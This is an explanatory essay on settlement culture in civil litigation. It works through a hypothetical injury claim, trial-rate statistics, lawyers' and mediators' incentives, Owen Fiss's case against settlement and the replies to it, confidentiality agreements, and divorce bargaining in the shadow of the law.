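# Settlement pressure, coercive mediation and the case against settlement culture

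## Why most disputes settle, and who gains when they do

A settlement is an agreement between the parties to a dispute that ends it without a judgment. It is a contract that a court will enforce, and usually one side pays and the other gives up the right to sue. The alternative is adjudication, in which a judge or jury decides the facts and the law, and the decision binds both parties. Trials are now rare in American and English civil courts, and many judges and lawyers think settling is normally the better way to end a case. That view and the practices built on it are called settlement culture. Its critics object that it produces unfair agreements and deprives the public of the law that judgments would make. Its defenders answer that settlement is cheaper and quicker than trial and often closer to what the parties want. Much of the argument concerns people who are not parties to the dispute.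 Judges, lawyers and mediators help bring settlements about, companies have begun to hand some of that work to AI systems, and many of those involved have their own reasons to prefer agreement.

### One injury claim, from complaint to release

In a hypothetical but ordinary American case, a van and a car collide at a junction, and each driver says the other ran a red light. The driver of the car, a warehouse worker, breaks her wrist and misses four months of work. The van driver has liability insurance, so his insurer hires the defence lawyer and will pay any award. The worker's lawyer takes the case for a contingent fee of a third of whatever she recovers, and gets nothing if she loses.

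The lawsuit opens with a complaint, in which she sets out what happened and what she wants. The defence files an answer denying fault. The lawyers then spend months in discovery, exchanging medical records and questioning witnesses under oath. Either side can ask the judge to end the case early, for instance because the evidence could not support a verdict for the other. If the case continues, the judge sets a trial date and, in many courts, orders the parties to try mediation before then.

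Mediation is negotiation helped by a third person who has no power to decide the dispute. It may begin with a joint session. After that, the mediator usually puts the two sides in separate rooms and carries offers and arguments between them, meeting each side in private sessions known as caucuses. The mediator keeps what each side confides in a caucus secret unless that side agrees to release it, and so soon knows more about both sides' limits than either side knows about the other's.

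*Making Deals in Court-Connected Mediation* (Welsh, 2001) draws on research into civil cases to describe sessions in which lawyers dominated and their clients played little or no part. Mediators increasingly skipped the joint session or cut it short to get to the caucuses. Lawyers picked mediators for their skill at valuing cases, and surprisingly few of the resulting agreements included anything except money. Early supporters of court-connected mediation had promised that disputants would talk to each other and devise their own solutions.

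If the two sides cannot agree, they have reached an impasse, and the case continues toward trial. If they agree on, say, $54,000, the worker signs a release giving up every claim arising from the collision, the insurer pays, and the lawyers file a notice that ends the lawsuit. No one has decided who ran the light, and the case sets no precedent, which is a ruling on a point of law that later courts follow. The legal scholar Owen Fiss argued against settlement partly because it leads to the loss of such rulings, though a case about a broken wrist at a junction would probably not have made new law anyway.

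### How many cases reach trial

US federal district courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to 30 September 2025, and only 1,681 of them (0.4 per cent) reached trial, according to the federal judiciary's *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. The worker's claim would most likely be in a state court. The closest federal cases are motor-vehicle injury suits between citizens of different states, of which 37 out of 5,333 (0.7 per cent) reached trial.

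U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken* shows that the share of federal civil cases reaching trial fell from 4.3 per cent in 1990 to 1.1 per cent in 2015. The Northern District of Florida distorts the latest figure because it closed 149,260 cases in 2025, according to U.S. Courts. Most of them probably belonged to the mass litigation over 3M's military earplugs. Bloomberg Law's *3M Closes on Defective Earplug Litigation Spanning 390,000 Cases* (2025) reported that this litigation involved more than 390,000 cases and ended in September 2025. Without that district, the national share rises to 0.65 per cent at most. The decline is still real, because the number of trials also fell, from 9,263 in 1990 to 1,681 in the latest figures.

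Courts in England and Wales try a larger share of claims. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that the county courts received 1,938,000 claims in 2025. Defendants contested 279,000 claims that year, and the courts held 54,000 trials. That is roughly 3 trials for every 100 claims, or 19 for every 100 defended claims. The comparison is loose because many of the trials came from claims made the year before. New claims reached 571,250 in April to June 2026, the most in any quarter since the series began in 2009, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026). The Law Gazette reports 82,000 defended claims and 12,000 trials for the same months.

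Subtracting trials from the total number of cases overstates how many settle, because many cases end with neither a trial nor an agreement. In England, 93 per cent of the 1.2 million judgments in 2025 were default judgments, which a court enters because the defendant never responded. Other cases end because a judge dismisses them on a motion, or because the claimant gives up and gets nothing.

Eisenberg and Lanvers (2009), in *What is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?*, examined about 3,300 cases in two federal districts, one in Pennsylvania and one in Georgia. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) summarises their estimate of the settlement rate as about two-thirds, with wide variation between types of case. American lawyers often repeat a much higher figure, 95 per cent. Eisenberg and Lanvers also noted that the rate depends on the purpose of measuring it. Someone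 using settlement as a sign that plaintiffs got something will not want to count a suit the plaintiff dropped for nothing, but someone counting disputes that ended without a final ruling might include it.

Injury claims settle more often than most civil cases. In *Let's Stop Spreading Rumors About Settlement and Litigation*, Barkai and Kent examined 4,000 docket sheets (the court's running list of events in a case) in Hawaii and found that 88 per cent of tort cases, which involve careless driving and other civil wrongs, settled. The rate for most other civil cases was nearer 50 per cent. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (2017) used the closing statements of contingent-fee lawyers. According to the trade news service WorkCompCentral, it found that about 84 per cent of cases settled, 13 per cent were abandoned and less than 2 per cent were tried or otherwise adjudicated.

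Official records can also undercount settlements. Federal courts' codes for how cases ended are often wrong, and *Estimating the Impact of Case Management in MDLs* (2025), a study of mass litigation, found that most cases coded as dropped had a settlement noted on the docket. So settlement is typical for a case like the worker's and much less so for a disputed debt or contract, but nobody has an exact national figure. Even a perfect count would leave out the terms, which the parties usually keep private.

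### What the parties, lawyers and courts gain

Suppose both lawyers think the worker has a 60 per cent chance of winning at trial, and that a jury would award her $100,000 if she won. The expected judgment, meaning the award multiplied by the chance of winning it, is $60,000. That is one benchmark of a fair settlement, though she would never receive that much herself. Her lawyer would take a third, leaving $40,000 on average, and she would pay $15,000 for expert witnesses and other trial expenses, win or lose. Going to trial is therefore worth $25,000 to her, the same amount she would keep from a $37,500 settlement after the lawyer's fee.

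The insurer would pay the same $60,000 on average, plus $20,000 for its own defence, so it expects a trial to cost $80,000. Any payment between $37,500 and $80,000 leaves both sides better off than a trial would. This settlement range is the basic reason why disputes settle. A $54,000 settlement is less than the expected judgment, but the worker takes home $36,000 of it, well above what a trial was worth to her.

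She has more reason to settle than the averages suggest. If she goes to trial, she has a 40 per cent chance of finishing with no award and a $15,000 bill, while the insurer has hundreds of similar files across which its wins and losses can even out. Waiting also hurts her more than the insurer. In England the median time from claim to trial for larger cases was still 55.9 weeks in the spring of 2026, and David Whitmore of the Consumer Legal Association told the Law Gazette that delay can hold up an injured person's treatment and rehabilitation as well as their compensation.

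There is some evidence that claimants lose little by settling. The New York study compared what plaintiffs received in settlements with what they received through adjudication and found relatively little difference after allowing for the risk of going to trial, which fits the arithmetic above. But this is an average, and it could hide many plaintiffs who took far too little alongside others who did well.

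Her lawyer's interests are close to hers but not identical. If the insurer's last offer is $33,000, she would keep $22,000, which is $3,000 less than trial is worth to her, so on these numbers she should refuse. Her lawyer would collect $11,000 now. A trial would raise the expected fee to $20,000, but if it took another 150 hours of work, the extra $9,000 would come to $60 an hour, and most lawyers can earn more than that by taking another case. A lawyer who recommends accepting the $33,000 may sincerely believe the advice. The defence lawyer typically bills by the hour and so is tempted to go to trial, although an insurer that sees too many expensive trials can send its cases to another firm.

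Courts gain time when cases settle. A case that settles on Monday can free a courtroom for the rest of the week, and a judge with hundreds of pending cases could try only a fraction of them. Baruch Bush (2008) traces how this need to save time shaped American mediation in *Staying in Orbit, or Breaking Free*. The modern movement grew out of attempts to calm racial conflict in the cities in the late 1960s, when mediation was mainly a tool of labour relations. In the 1970s courts used it to divert cases, in the 1980s many of its supporters tried to make it independent of the legal system, and in the 1990s courts embraced it for case management and "settlement production". Baruch Bush took part in most of these events and offers his history as one interpretation, but Welsh saw the same shift in the courts' civil cases.

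Welsh thinks that courts misjudge their own interest when they value mediation only for the settlements it produces. Research on procedural justice, the study of whether people feel fairly treated by a process, indicates that disputants want to tell their story and to believe that someone with authority considered it. Those who get to do so are more likely to comply with the outcome and to respect the court that sent them to mediation. On this view, a court stands to gain compliance and respect from mediation as well as a cleared docket, and hurried mediation can put the first two at risk.

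### Why mediators may not charge by result

Mediators also gain, though in principle not from the outcome of any one case. They generally charge by the hour or the day, and the parties owe the money whether or not they agree. Under the Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which three American professional bodies adopted in 2005, a mediator should not agree to a fee that depends on the result of the mediation or the amount of the settlement.

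The wrist case shows why. A mediator paid 5 per cent of the settlement would have a stake in a high figure, which would put her on the worker's side about the amount. A flat bonus for any agreement would remove that bias but create a worse one. The worker does slightly better by refusing $33,000, and the mediator would gain if the worker failed to notice this and accepted. The mediator would also be less useful, because when she said that a jury might not believe the worker, the worker could not know whether this was an honest estimate or an attempt to get her to settle. The bonus would also fit poorly with the principle, prominent in the same standards, that the parties themselves decide whether to settle.

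The ban stops a mediator's fee from depending on whether a case settles, but it cannot do much about her need for future work. A private mediator depends on lawyers and insurers to hire her again. An insurer's claims manager may choose mediators dozens of times a year, while the worker will probably never need one again. If lawyers and insurers want files closed, they will give less work to a mediator whose cases often end in impasse. Some mediators advertise their settlement rate, the share of their cases that end in agreement, and a court may consider the same figure when it decides whether a mediation programme deserves its budget.

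The settlement rate is a flawed measure of quality because an agreement at $33,000 counts the same as one at $54,000, and an impasse counts as a failure even when walking out was the worker's best choice. A mediator can raise her rate by being good at the job, but also by taking easy cases or pressuring people to settle.

Reputation also restrains mediators. Injury lawyers who act for claimants hire mediators repeatedly, and one who saw a mediator bully a client into a poor deal can refuse to hire that mediator again. The incentive to push for settlement is therefore weaker and more diffuse than a bonus would be. It is hard to say how much weaker, because mediation is confidential and few outsiders hear what a mediator says in a caucus. Reputation also protects a claimant only if their lawyer hires mediators regularly and does not put a quick fee ahead of the claimant's interests.

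Critics of settlement culture most fear that a third party who gains from agreement will press hardest on the person least able to refuse. They have reason to suspect this, because a mediator who wants a deal has to get somebody to give ground, and the easiest person to move is the one who would be worst off without a deal. If the worker is two months behind with her rent, a reminder that trial is a year away will trouble her far more than it troubles the insurer. The mediator need not dislike her or even be aware of the pattern. But the pressure could also fall on the insurer, which would rather pay $79,000 than go to trial. A mediator who cares only about getting signatures may find it easier to talk a company into paying more than to talk an injured woman into taking less.

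The New York averages count somewhat against the suspicion, but every claimant in those data had a lawyer who could tell her roughly what her case was worth. Many litigants have no lawyer. In England and Wales in the last quarter of 2025, only the claimant had a lawyer in 41 per cent of contested claims, and only the defendant had one in 3 per cent. American state courts handle mostly routine, low-value claims, and *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* notes that high-volume corporate plaintiffs often bring them against individuals without lawyers. A mediator's prediction of the judge's decision may be the only legal opinion such a defendant hears before she settles.

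## Owen Fiss's argument against settlement, and the replies

In January 1984, American law teachers met in San Francisco, partly to celebrate their association's new section on alternative dispute resolution (ADR), which means mediation and other substitutes for trial. Owen Fiss, a professor at Yale Law School, attacked the whole ADR movement in his speech there. He published the speech that May as *Against Settlement* (1984), and the Fordham Law Review held a symposium on it twenty-five years later.

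Settlement was then becoming official policy. Derek Bok, the president of Harvard, wanted law schools to teach reconciliation as well as legal combat. A 1983 change to the federal rules had made settlement an explicit purpose of judges' pretrial conferences, and a committee was proposing that a party who refused an offer and then did worse at trial should pay the other side's legal fees. Fiss thought this support for settlement rested on a false picture of a lawsuit, in which two neighbours quarrel, fail to agree and ask a stranger to decide. If courts only resolved such quarrels, a settlement would be as good as a judgment and much cheaper.

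Fiss objected that many lawsuits differ from a quarrel between neighbours. One side may be far richer. The person who agrees to a settlement may have no authority to bind everyone it affects. The court may have to supervise the parties for years afterwards. Fiss also argued that a judge has a public duty to do justice, which requires more than ending a quarrel.

Fiss compared settlement to plea bargaining, in which a defendant pleads guilty for a lighter charge or sentence. He wrote that in both, people often consent under coercion, someone without authority may strike the bargain, and a court that has held no trial is badly placed to deal with what follows. Both reduce the court's caseload but may leave justice undone. The comparison is strained in one respect, since a defendant who refuses a plea bargain may face extra years in prison, while a claimant who refuses a settlement usually risks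 only money and time. But in both cases the court accepts an agreement instead of finding out what happened.

Fiss's objections support two separate conclusions. One is that settlement is unfair to the weaker party. The other is that settlement deprives the public of something even when both parties are satisfied, because no court lays down a rule, establishes the facts or declares that anyone did wrong. Many replies to Fiss answer only one of these conclusions.

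### Money and bargaining power

Fiss had in mind cases such as a member of a racial minority accusing the police of brutality, or a worker suing a large corporation over an injury. Poverty can lead these people to settle for less. They may need money immediately, or be unable to afford the investigation needed to estimate what their case is worth. They may also be unable to pay for a trial, or for the extra work that a rich opponent can force on them during discovery.

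Fiss rejected the common answer that settlement at least spares a poor claimant the cost of a trial, arguing that the defendant can estimate that cost and deduct it from the offer. In the wrist case, trial expenses lower the least the worker would accept from $60,000 to $37,500, even though she never has to spend the money if she settles. But the insurer's own costs raise the most it would pay by $20,000. Costs therefore widen the settlement range, and the worker loses by them only if she is less able than the insurer to hold out. Fiss thought this was usually the case and doubted that rich defendants were often as anxious to settle as poor claimants.

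Issacharoff and Klonoff (2009), in *The Public Value of Settlement*, reply that the market for lawyers has changed since Fiss wrote. They describe large claimants' firms that pool cases, share costs and can afford to lose. Until the late 1990s the tobacco industry could claim that it had never paid anything for smoking injuries, despite hundreds of lawsuits. In 1997 and 1998 it settled claims by state governments for more than $240 billion. Merck paid $4.85 billion to settle about 50,000 claims over its painkiller Vioxx. By then some judges worried that large group claims were forcing defendants to settle weak cases, because no company wants to risk its survival on one jury's verdict.

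This is a good reply for mass injuries, but it does little for someone whose claim no such firm wants. A tenant or debtor without a lawyer is in much the same position as in 1984. Fiss had also anticipated part of the reply, arguing that contingent fees leave a poor client dependent on what lawyers are willing to invest, that lawyers offer them only in certain kinds of case, and that they don't help a poor defendant.

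Moffitt (2009), in *Three Things To Be Against ("Settlement" Not Included)*, objects instead that trials also disadvantage poor parties. Much of modern litigation takes place in discovery, where a judge gives a poor party little practical protection. Federal funding for legal aid had fallen, after inflation, to less than half its 1980 level, and many poor people had to handle their own cases. Moffitt also disputes that money is the same as power, because the party with less money may have the law on its side. He gives the example of a friend whose employer had far more money than he did. When the friend asked for paternity leave, his boss gave a vague answer until the friend mentioned that state law entitled him to it and that his wife was a law professor.

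Fiss admitted that wealth distorts trials too, but he argued that a judge can reduce the distortion by asking questions, calling witnesses or bringing in outsiders. In a case about Texas prisons, the judge ordered the federal government to join and investigate the prisoners' complaints, and he eventually found constitutional violations throughout the system. Coleman and Silver (1986) argue similarly in *Justice in Settlements* that rich parties may have better lawyers at trial, but judges and appeal courts can correct some of the imbalance, while settlement has no equivalent safeguard.

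That is a real advantage of trials, though Fiss expected its effect to be small, and it helps only those who can get to trial. Given the New York averages for claimants with lawyers, the argument that settlement is unfair to the weaker party is strongest where one side has no lawyer and cannot afford to wait.

### Who can consent for a group

Settlement is appealing largely because the parties consent to it, but Fiss doubted that the right people always give that consent. He cited a shareholder of the Curtis Publishing Company who sued several of its officers on the company's behalf, alleging mismanagement and waste. The company then settled privately with the officers, and the shareholders lost their chance to get an account of what had happened. Governments have a similar problem because their leaders change. The US Justice Department had negotiated a settlement to address racial discrimination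 in Birmingham, Alabama, but in March 1984 it announced that it would support white employees who were attacking the policy that followed.

The difficulty is greatest in a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. Fiss mentioned a case brought for everyone who had bought a Cuisinart food processor between 1972 and 1982, a group that existed only for the lawsuit. A judge has to approve the settlement of a class action, but Fiss thought this a poor safeguard. The judge has to compare the deal with the judgment a trial might have produced, without holding a full trial. By then the lawyers on both sides want the deal approved, so neither side argues against it.

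The Cuisinart case also shows why many people accept class actions despite this. According to Coleman and Silver, each buyer claimed between $32 and $75, too little for anyone to sue over alone. But the class had more than 1.5 million members and the law allowed triple damages, so the company could have owed up to $337.5 million. The buyers had almost no say in the case, but their lawyers had considerable bargaining power. Issacharoff and Klonoff argue that the most important thing for claims like these is that somebody brings the case at all.

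They concede that Fiss's argument about consent is stronger than his argument about bargaining power. Members of a class claiming damages receive notice and can object or leave, and when one lawyer settles for a group of separate clients, each client must agree in writing. But these protections have gaps. In some class settlements, the lawyers took large fees while their clients got discount coupons of little value.

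Their best reply is that a trial does not give group members a voice either. A Florida class action against tobacco companies had an estimated 700,000 members, and those not named in the suit played little or no part in the trial. Fiss had accepted that a representative can mislead a court as well as strike a bad bargain, but he thought a judgment relied less on the representative because its authority comes from the law. This explains why a judgment may bind people who never agreed to it, but it does not ensure that they get a good result, because a judge depends largely on the evidence and arguments that the class lawyers choose to present.

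### Supervising a settlement

A court that orders a school district to desegregate may have to supervise it for decades. If the parties settle such a case, they usually ask the judge to enter their agreement as a court order, called a consent decree. Fiss thought this left the court in a weak position when one side later asked to change the decree.

Fiss's main example was a decree that governed the American meat-packing industry for almost half a century. The companies had agreed to it in 1920, and in 1960 a judge had to decide whether the original danger to competition had passed. Because no trial had established what the danger was, he had to reconstruct the state of the industry forty years earlier. Fiss also believed that judges hesitate to punish officials for breaking a decree that rests only on consent. In litigation over Willowbrook, a New York institution for people with intellectual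 disabilities, a court refused to hold the governor in contempt after the legislature cut off funding for the committee overseeing the reforms.

Issacharoff and Klonoff reply by pointing to settlements that courts supervised closely. In 2000 Coca-Cola settled a discrimination suit by 2,200 current and former African-American employees. It paid $192.5 million and accepted a seven-member task force, under court supervision, to oversee its employment practices for four years. The task force's recommendations bound the company unless it persuaded the judge otherwise. So the parties can write strong supervision into a settlement, but only if the defendant accepts it. The Coca-Cola arrangement also lasted only four years, so it does not test Fiss's worry about a judge who inherits a decree decades later.

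Some observers also thought that defendants comply more readily with orders they have agreed to. Fiss suspected that they comply because the agreed orders require less of them. Compliance rates alone cannot show who is right, because defendants tend to resist more when a court demands more.

### Justice and peace

In *The History of an Idea* (2009), his contribution to the Fordham symposium, Fiss called the part of his original article about unequal power, consent and supervision "labored". He rested his case instead on the article's last argument, that courts exist to do justice and a settlement offers only peace. In his view, judges are public officials whose duty is to interpret the Constitution and statutes and make reality conform to them. The parties to a school desegregation case may agree on terms they can live with and still leave the schools segregated.

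Fiss traced this view to his work for the Justice Department in the 1960s. In Alabama he watched Judge Frank Johnson order the desegregation of schools against intense local hostility. Johnson heard everyone affected, tried the facts in open court and gave public reasons for his decisions. In Cleveland, in a case about a union's racial discrimination, a judge told Fiss and his opponents how he would probably rule, hoping they would settle before trial. Fiss refused, the judge ruled as he had threatened, and an appeals court promptly reversed him.

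Menkel-Meadow, a law professor who has also worked as a mediator, asks whether the public has the right to put its needs ahead of the parties'. In *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?* (1995) she accuses settlement's critics of "litigation romanticism", meaning untested assumptions about what courts can do, and of neglecting the people in the dispute. Someone who brings a sexual harassment claim may want compensation and an end to the matter, without having their private life debated in public.

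Fiss said in 1984 that he did not want to force anyone to litigate. He objected that society encourages settlement without noticing what it gives up. This answers Menkel-Meadow's objection as long as he is criticizing only official encouragement. But in 2009 he went further and said that judges should neither promote nor approve settlements, even in mass injury cases. Erichson (2009) explains in *Foreword* that a class settlement binds nobody until a court approves it, so Fiss's position would affect claimants directly.

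Asbestos litigation shows how much harm this could do. The Supreme Court struck down a large asbestos settlement in 1997, and one prominent claimants' lawyer said the ruling left thousands of people waiting for money they would gladly have taken. Issacharoff and Klonoff point out that some people with asbestos injuries might die before a trial could decide their claims. Fiss suggested that someone other than a judge could arrange large settlements, as a special master did for the families of people killed in the September 11 attacks. But Congress created that scheme, and most injured people cannot expect it to do the same for them.

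Menkel-Meadow also argues that settlements, as well as judgments, can achieve justice. Courts mostly award money, while a settlement can include an apology or a change in conduct. A divided result may also fit the evidence better than a complete win for one side. If nobody can tell who ran the red light, paying the worker half of her losses reflects that uncertainty, unlike an all-or-nothing verdict.

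In Moffitt's example of what an agreement can do, the US Postal Service accused a band called The Postal Service of infringing its trademark. The two sides agreed to terms that no court would have ordered: the band would keep its name, promote the mail to its fans and play at a Postal Service event. Such deals may be unusual in ordinary litigation, though, since Welsh found that few court-mediated agreements contained anything except money. They also answer only the charge that settlement serves the parties badly, because even an excellent private bargain gives later litigants no ruling to rely on.

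Fiss rejected the compromise of letting car crashes settle and sending discrimination cases to trial, because he thought no one could sort cases reliably in advance. The type of claim may not show whether a ruling is needed or a party is poor. Menkel-Meadow spent two months mediating small car-accident claims in Los Angeles. Lawyers argued about how a jury's racial make-up would change the value of a case, insurers resisted what they saw as widespread fraud, and people disagreed about whether anyone really stops at a yellow light. She came to see some force in Fiss's objection and moved closer to his view, although she still thought most disputes could properly settle.

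### What the public loses, and how precedent becomes skewed

Suppose a company's heater catches fire, and the company settles with the first family to sue. The family may be entirely satisfied with its money, but other owners have no judgment from which to learn what the company's engineers knew. Later courts have no ruling on whether the warning label was adequate, and no public official has said that the company did wrong.

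Issacharoff and Klonoff think the public can partly fill these gaps, since most people assume that a company paying a large sum had some reason to fear the evidence. But companies also settle to save costs, so a payment alone does not show that a defendant was probably liable. If the insurer in the wrist case had only a 10 per cent chance of losing $100,000, a trial would still cost it $30,000 on average, including legal fees, and settling for $20,000 would save it money.

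The lack of a finding can also have legal consequences. Coleman and Silver discuss a securities-fraud case in which an underwriter, a firm that helps a company sell its shares, wanted the company to cover the underwriter's liability. The court refused because this would undermine the law against fraud. If the defendants had settled before any finding of deliberate wrongdoing, the underwriter could have claimed the money under its contract. Coleman and Silver accept that the example may be a poor one if the rule against such payments was mistaken. They argue more broadly that parties can use a settlement to do what the law would otherwise forbid.

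It is harder to say how many precedents a society needs. Richard Posner, a judge and economist of law who favoured settlement, accepted that courts would produce too few if too many cases settled. The philosopher David Luban defended Fiss's public argument in 1995 but, in Menkel-Meadow's summary, thought that courts already issued so many inconsistent rulings that more cases could make the law less clear. On this view, fewer trials need not harm the law much.

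Which cases reach judgment matters more than how many do. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal sociologist Marc Galanter distinguished repeat players, such as insurers, which have many similar disputes, from "one-shotters", such as an injured person who goes to court once. A one-shotter cares about the result of one case, while a repeat player also cares about the rule the case might produce, so it can settle the cases it expects to lose and litigate those it expects to win. Galanter expected this to skew precedents in favour of repeat players.

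An insurer might face 100 claims of $50,000 each, all depending on the same disputed clause in its policy. In half of them, the facts are sympathetic and the claimant has a 70 per cent chance of winning. In the other half, the chance is 30 per cent. If courts decided all 100, each side would win about 50. But the insurer could settle the 50 stronger claims and litigate the rest.

| | Cases decided | Claimants win | Insurer wins |
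|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim goes to judgment | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| The insurer settles the stronger claims | 50 | 15 | 35 |

A lawyer who later looks up the decisions will see that the insurer won 70 per cent of them. Taken at face value, that record suggests that a typical new claim has an expected judgment of $15,000, although the true average is $25,000. To get this result, the insurer could pay $45,000 for each of the stronger claims, which were worth $35,000 on average. That would cost an extra $500,000 in all, but the insurer would save $10 million if 1,000 later claimants each accepted $10,000 less than they otherwise would have.

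In this example, every claimant who settled did better than they could have expected at trial, but the settlements harmed later claimants who had no part in the negotiations. So evidence that settling claimants receive fair amounts, such as the New York study's, cannot show that settlement is harmless to the law.

Several things can weaken the effect. Experienced lawyers may know that the reported cases are unrepresentative, and a single ruling from a high court can outweigh dozens from lower ones. The large claimants' firms that Issacharoff and Klonoff describe are also repeat players, so they can look for good test cases too. But they need a client willing to refuse a settlement and take the case to judgment. If the insurer offers that client $45,000 for a claim worth $35,000, the lawyer must pass on the offer, and the client has good reason to accept it.

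### Secret settlements and non-disclosure agreements

Secrecy makes it harder for later claimants to correct for this. If the insurer's 50 generous settlements are confidential, the next lawyer sees only the 35 defeats. Luban therefore concentrated on secrecy. According to Menkel-Meadow, he accepted that a modern legal system needs settlements but wanted them to be public, along with the facts the parties uncovered in discovery.

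Harassment claims are a difficult test of his proposal. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) can protect a claimant who does not want future employers or strangers to know what happened. It also protects the person accused, who may pay more for silence, and leaves the next employee without a warning. In October 2017 Jodi Kantor and Megan Twohey reported in the New York Times that the film producer Harvey Weinstein had reached at least eight settlements with women. Zelda Perkins, a former Weinstein assistant who had signed an NDA in London in 1998, broke it in 2017 and then campaigned to change the law.

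In secret settlements, the public harm that Fiss described falls on particular people. Both parties can gain from an agreement that endangers a third person, who has no say in the negotiation. A complete ban on secrecy would protect that person, but it would also stop claimants from trading secrecy for money and might discourage some from coming forward.

The US Speak Out Act of 2022 avoids most of this problem because it lets an employer ask for silence when it settles a claim. It only stops courts from enforcing NDAs about sexual harassment or assault that people signed before the dispute arose, such as a clause in an employment contract. California goes further and, since 2019, has barred settlements from hiding the facts of a harassment claim once the claimant has filed it with a court or government agency. The parties can keep the amount secret, and the claimant can ask to conceal their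 identity. This protects much of the claimant's privacy and still lets other people learn what happened. But an employer that wants secrecy has a reason to settle before the claimant files.

Since October 2025, the Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 has allowed victims of crime in England and Wales who signed an NDA to speak to the police, lawyers and support services, but not to the public. The Employment Rights Act 2025, passed in December 2025, is much broader. It will void clauses that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination at work, including clauses in settlements, once regulations bring the ban into force. Ministers had not yet done this at the start of 2026.

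The Act also lets ministers exempt some agreements, which could allow confidentiality when the worker asks for it. That would respect claimants who want privacy. But an employer could hint that its best offer depends on the worker making this request, and a worker who needs the money may then ask for confidentiality they do not want.

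## Divorce bargaining in the shadow of the law

Fiss worried about cases that end before a court applies the law to them. Five years before his article, *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979) had used the example of divorce to argue that the law affects those cases too, because people negotiate based on what they think a judge would order if they failed to agree. Probably fewer than 10 per cent of divorcing American couples brought a dispute before a judge. The rest agreed on terms themselves, and although a court had to approve nearly every divorce, the average uncontested hearing in Connecticut lasted four minutes. In England, courts changed where the child would live in only 0.6 per cent of uncontested cases. *Divorce Bargaining* (Mnookin, 1985) repeated that divorce law mainly affects couples who never ask a judge to decide.

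### Bargaining endowments

Suppose that when parents disagree, the law always gives the mother custody and a fixed share of the family's money, and gives the father two weekends a month with the children. This rule sets each parent's outside option, meaning what they can expect if they reach no agreement, and neither would accept a deal that left them worse off. Mnookin and Kornhauser called these legal claims bargaining endowments. The parents may still agree on something quite different. A father who wants more time with the children can offer money for it, and a mother who finds full-time care a burden may accept less money if he does more of the work.

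Changes in custody law also affect the settlements that parents negotiate out of court. By 1979 American courts usually decided custody by the best interests of the child, rather than by the older preference for mothers. This improved a father's chances at trial and so strengthened his position in negotiations. But a father who was content to see his children at weekends could use that stronger position to negotiate lower support payments. The change could therefore leave children living where they would have lived under the old rule, but with less money.

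Campaigners on both sides treat custody rules as important. Allen and Brinig report that men's groups generally support joint parenting laws, while some women's groups see them as a threat to the long-standing presumption that mothers should get custody.

### Trading money for custody

The law treats property, alimony, child support and custody as separate subjects, but to a couple the first three are all money. If their only asset is a $10,000 car and the husband wants to keep it, he can pay his wife a lump sum of $5,000. She would probably refuse $500 a year for ten years, because she would have to wait and he might stop paying, but she might prefer $2,000 a year for three years to the lump sum.

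Parents can also trade money for time with their children. Mnookin and Kornhauser expected this idea to offend some readers, but argued that a very poor parent would probably accept some sum for giving up a little custody, since the money could buy the child better food and housing. Most parents would still refuse to go below some minimum amount of time at any price.

A parent may also make such a trade out of fear. The best-interests test is so vague that the result of a custody trial can be close to a coin toss. Suppose each parent has an even chance of winning full custody or getting only visits. A father who is neutral about risk values this gamble as highly as having the child half the time. A mother who dreads losing might accept two days a week to avoid the gamble. Mnookin and Kornhauser called this result ironic and tragic because the parent who has to concede is the one unwilling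 to gamble with a child, as most people would expect a good parent to be.

A rule that split the child's time equally would remove the gamble. But Mnookin and Kornhauser thought it would probably be disastrous for a judge to impose equal custody on hostile parents, who would have to cooperate for years. So a rule that helps parents bargain can be a bad way to decide the cases in which bargaining fails.

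Uncertainty also makes it easier to bluff. If a court is certain to divide a couple's $10,000 of shares equally, and a trial would cost each spouse $1,000, each would end up with $4,000. A husband who threatens to sue unless his wife accepts $4,500 would get $5,500 if she agreed but only $4,000 if he sued. With good legal advice she will ignore him, unless she thinks he is spiteful enough to pay for a fight. But if the court might give all the shares to either spouse, he has a real chance of winning $10,000, and a cautious wife may give in.

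A father can likewise pretend to want custody so that the mother will settle for less money. Mnookin and Kornhauser mention this tactic, citing an interview with a court clerk in New Haven, but it is hard to say how common it is. *Lurking in the Shadow*, an article on trades of custody for property, warns that the many anecdotes reveal little about who makes such threats and reduce a varied practice to a caricature.

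One spouse can also make the process more expensive and painful for the other. The spouse who can better afford lawyers or bear the strain then has the advantage, even if both have the same legal rights.

### The settlement range

Danzon and Lillard, in *Settlement Out of Court*, credit the standard model of settlement to Landes, Gould, Posner and others. In this model, a claimant has a chance p of winning an award D, and a trial would cost the claimant Cp and the defendant Cd. The claimant should accept no less than pD − Cp (the floor), and the defendant should pay no more than pD + Cd (the ceiling).

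If the wrist case involved no contingent fee and a trial cost each side $20,000, the worker would still have a 60 per cent chance of winning $100,000, an expected judgment of $60,000. She would settle for no less than $40,000, and the insurer would pay no more than $80,000. The $40,000 difference is the combined cost of a trial, and the two sides are bargaining over who keeps that saving.

This assumes that they agree about her chances. If she thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of winning and the insurer thinks she has a 30 per cent chance, she will accept no less than $70,000 and the insurer will pay no more than $50,000, so the case goes to trial. Mnookin and Kornhauser list such overconfidence, along with spite, among the reasons a few couples still go to court.

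The rule on legal fees also changes the range, so it affects how much one side pays the other even in cases that settle before trial. In the American system each side normally pays its own lawyers. *The Effects of Fee Shifting on the Settlement Rate* compares this with the British rule, under which the loser pays for both sides. On the numbers above, the British rule would raise the range to between $44,000 and $84,000. If the worker had only a 30 per cent chance of winning, it would instead lower both ends by $8,000.

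Now suppose the worker is behind with her rent, and an award after trial is worth only 70 per cent as much to her as the same sum today. The expected judgment of $60,000 is then worth $42,000 to her. She still has to pay $20,000 for the trial as the case proceeds, so the lowest settlement she would accept falls to $22,000.

| | Worker's floor | Insurer's ceiling | Halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|
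| She can wait | $40,000 | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| She needs money now | $22,000 | $80,000 | $51,000 |

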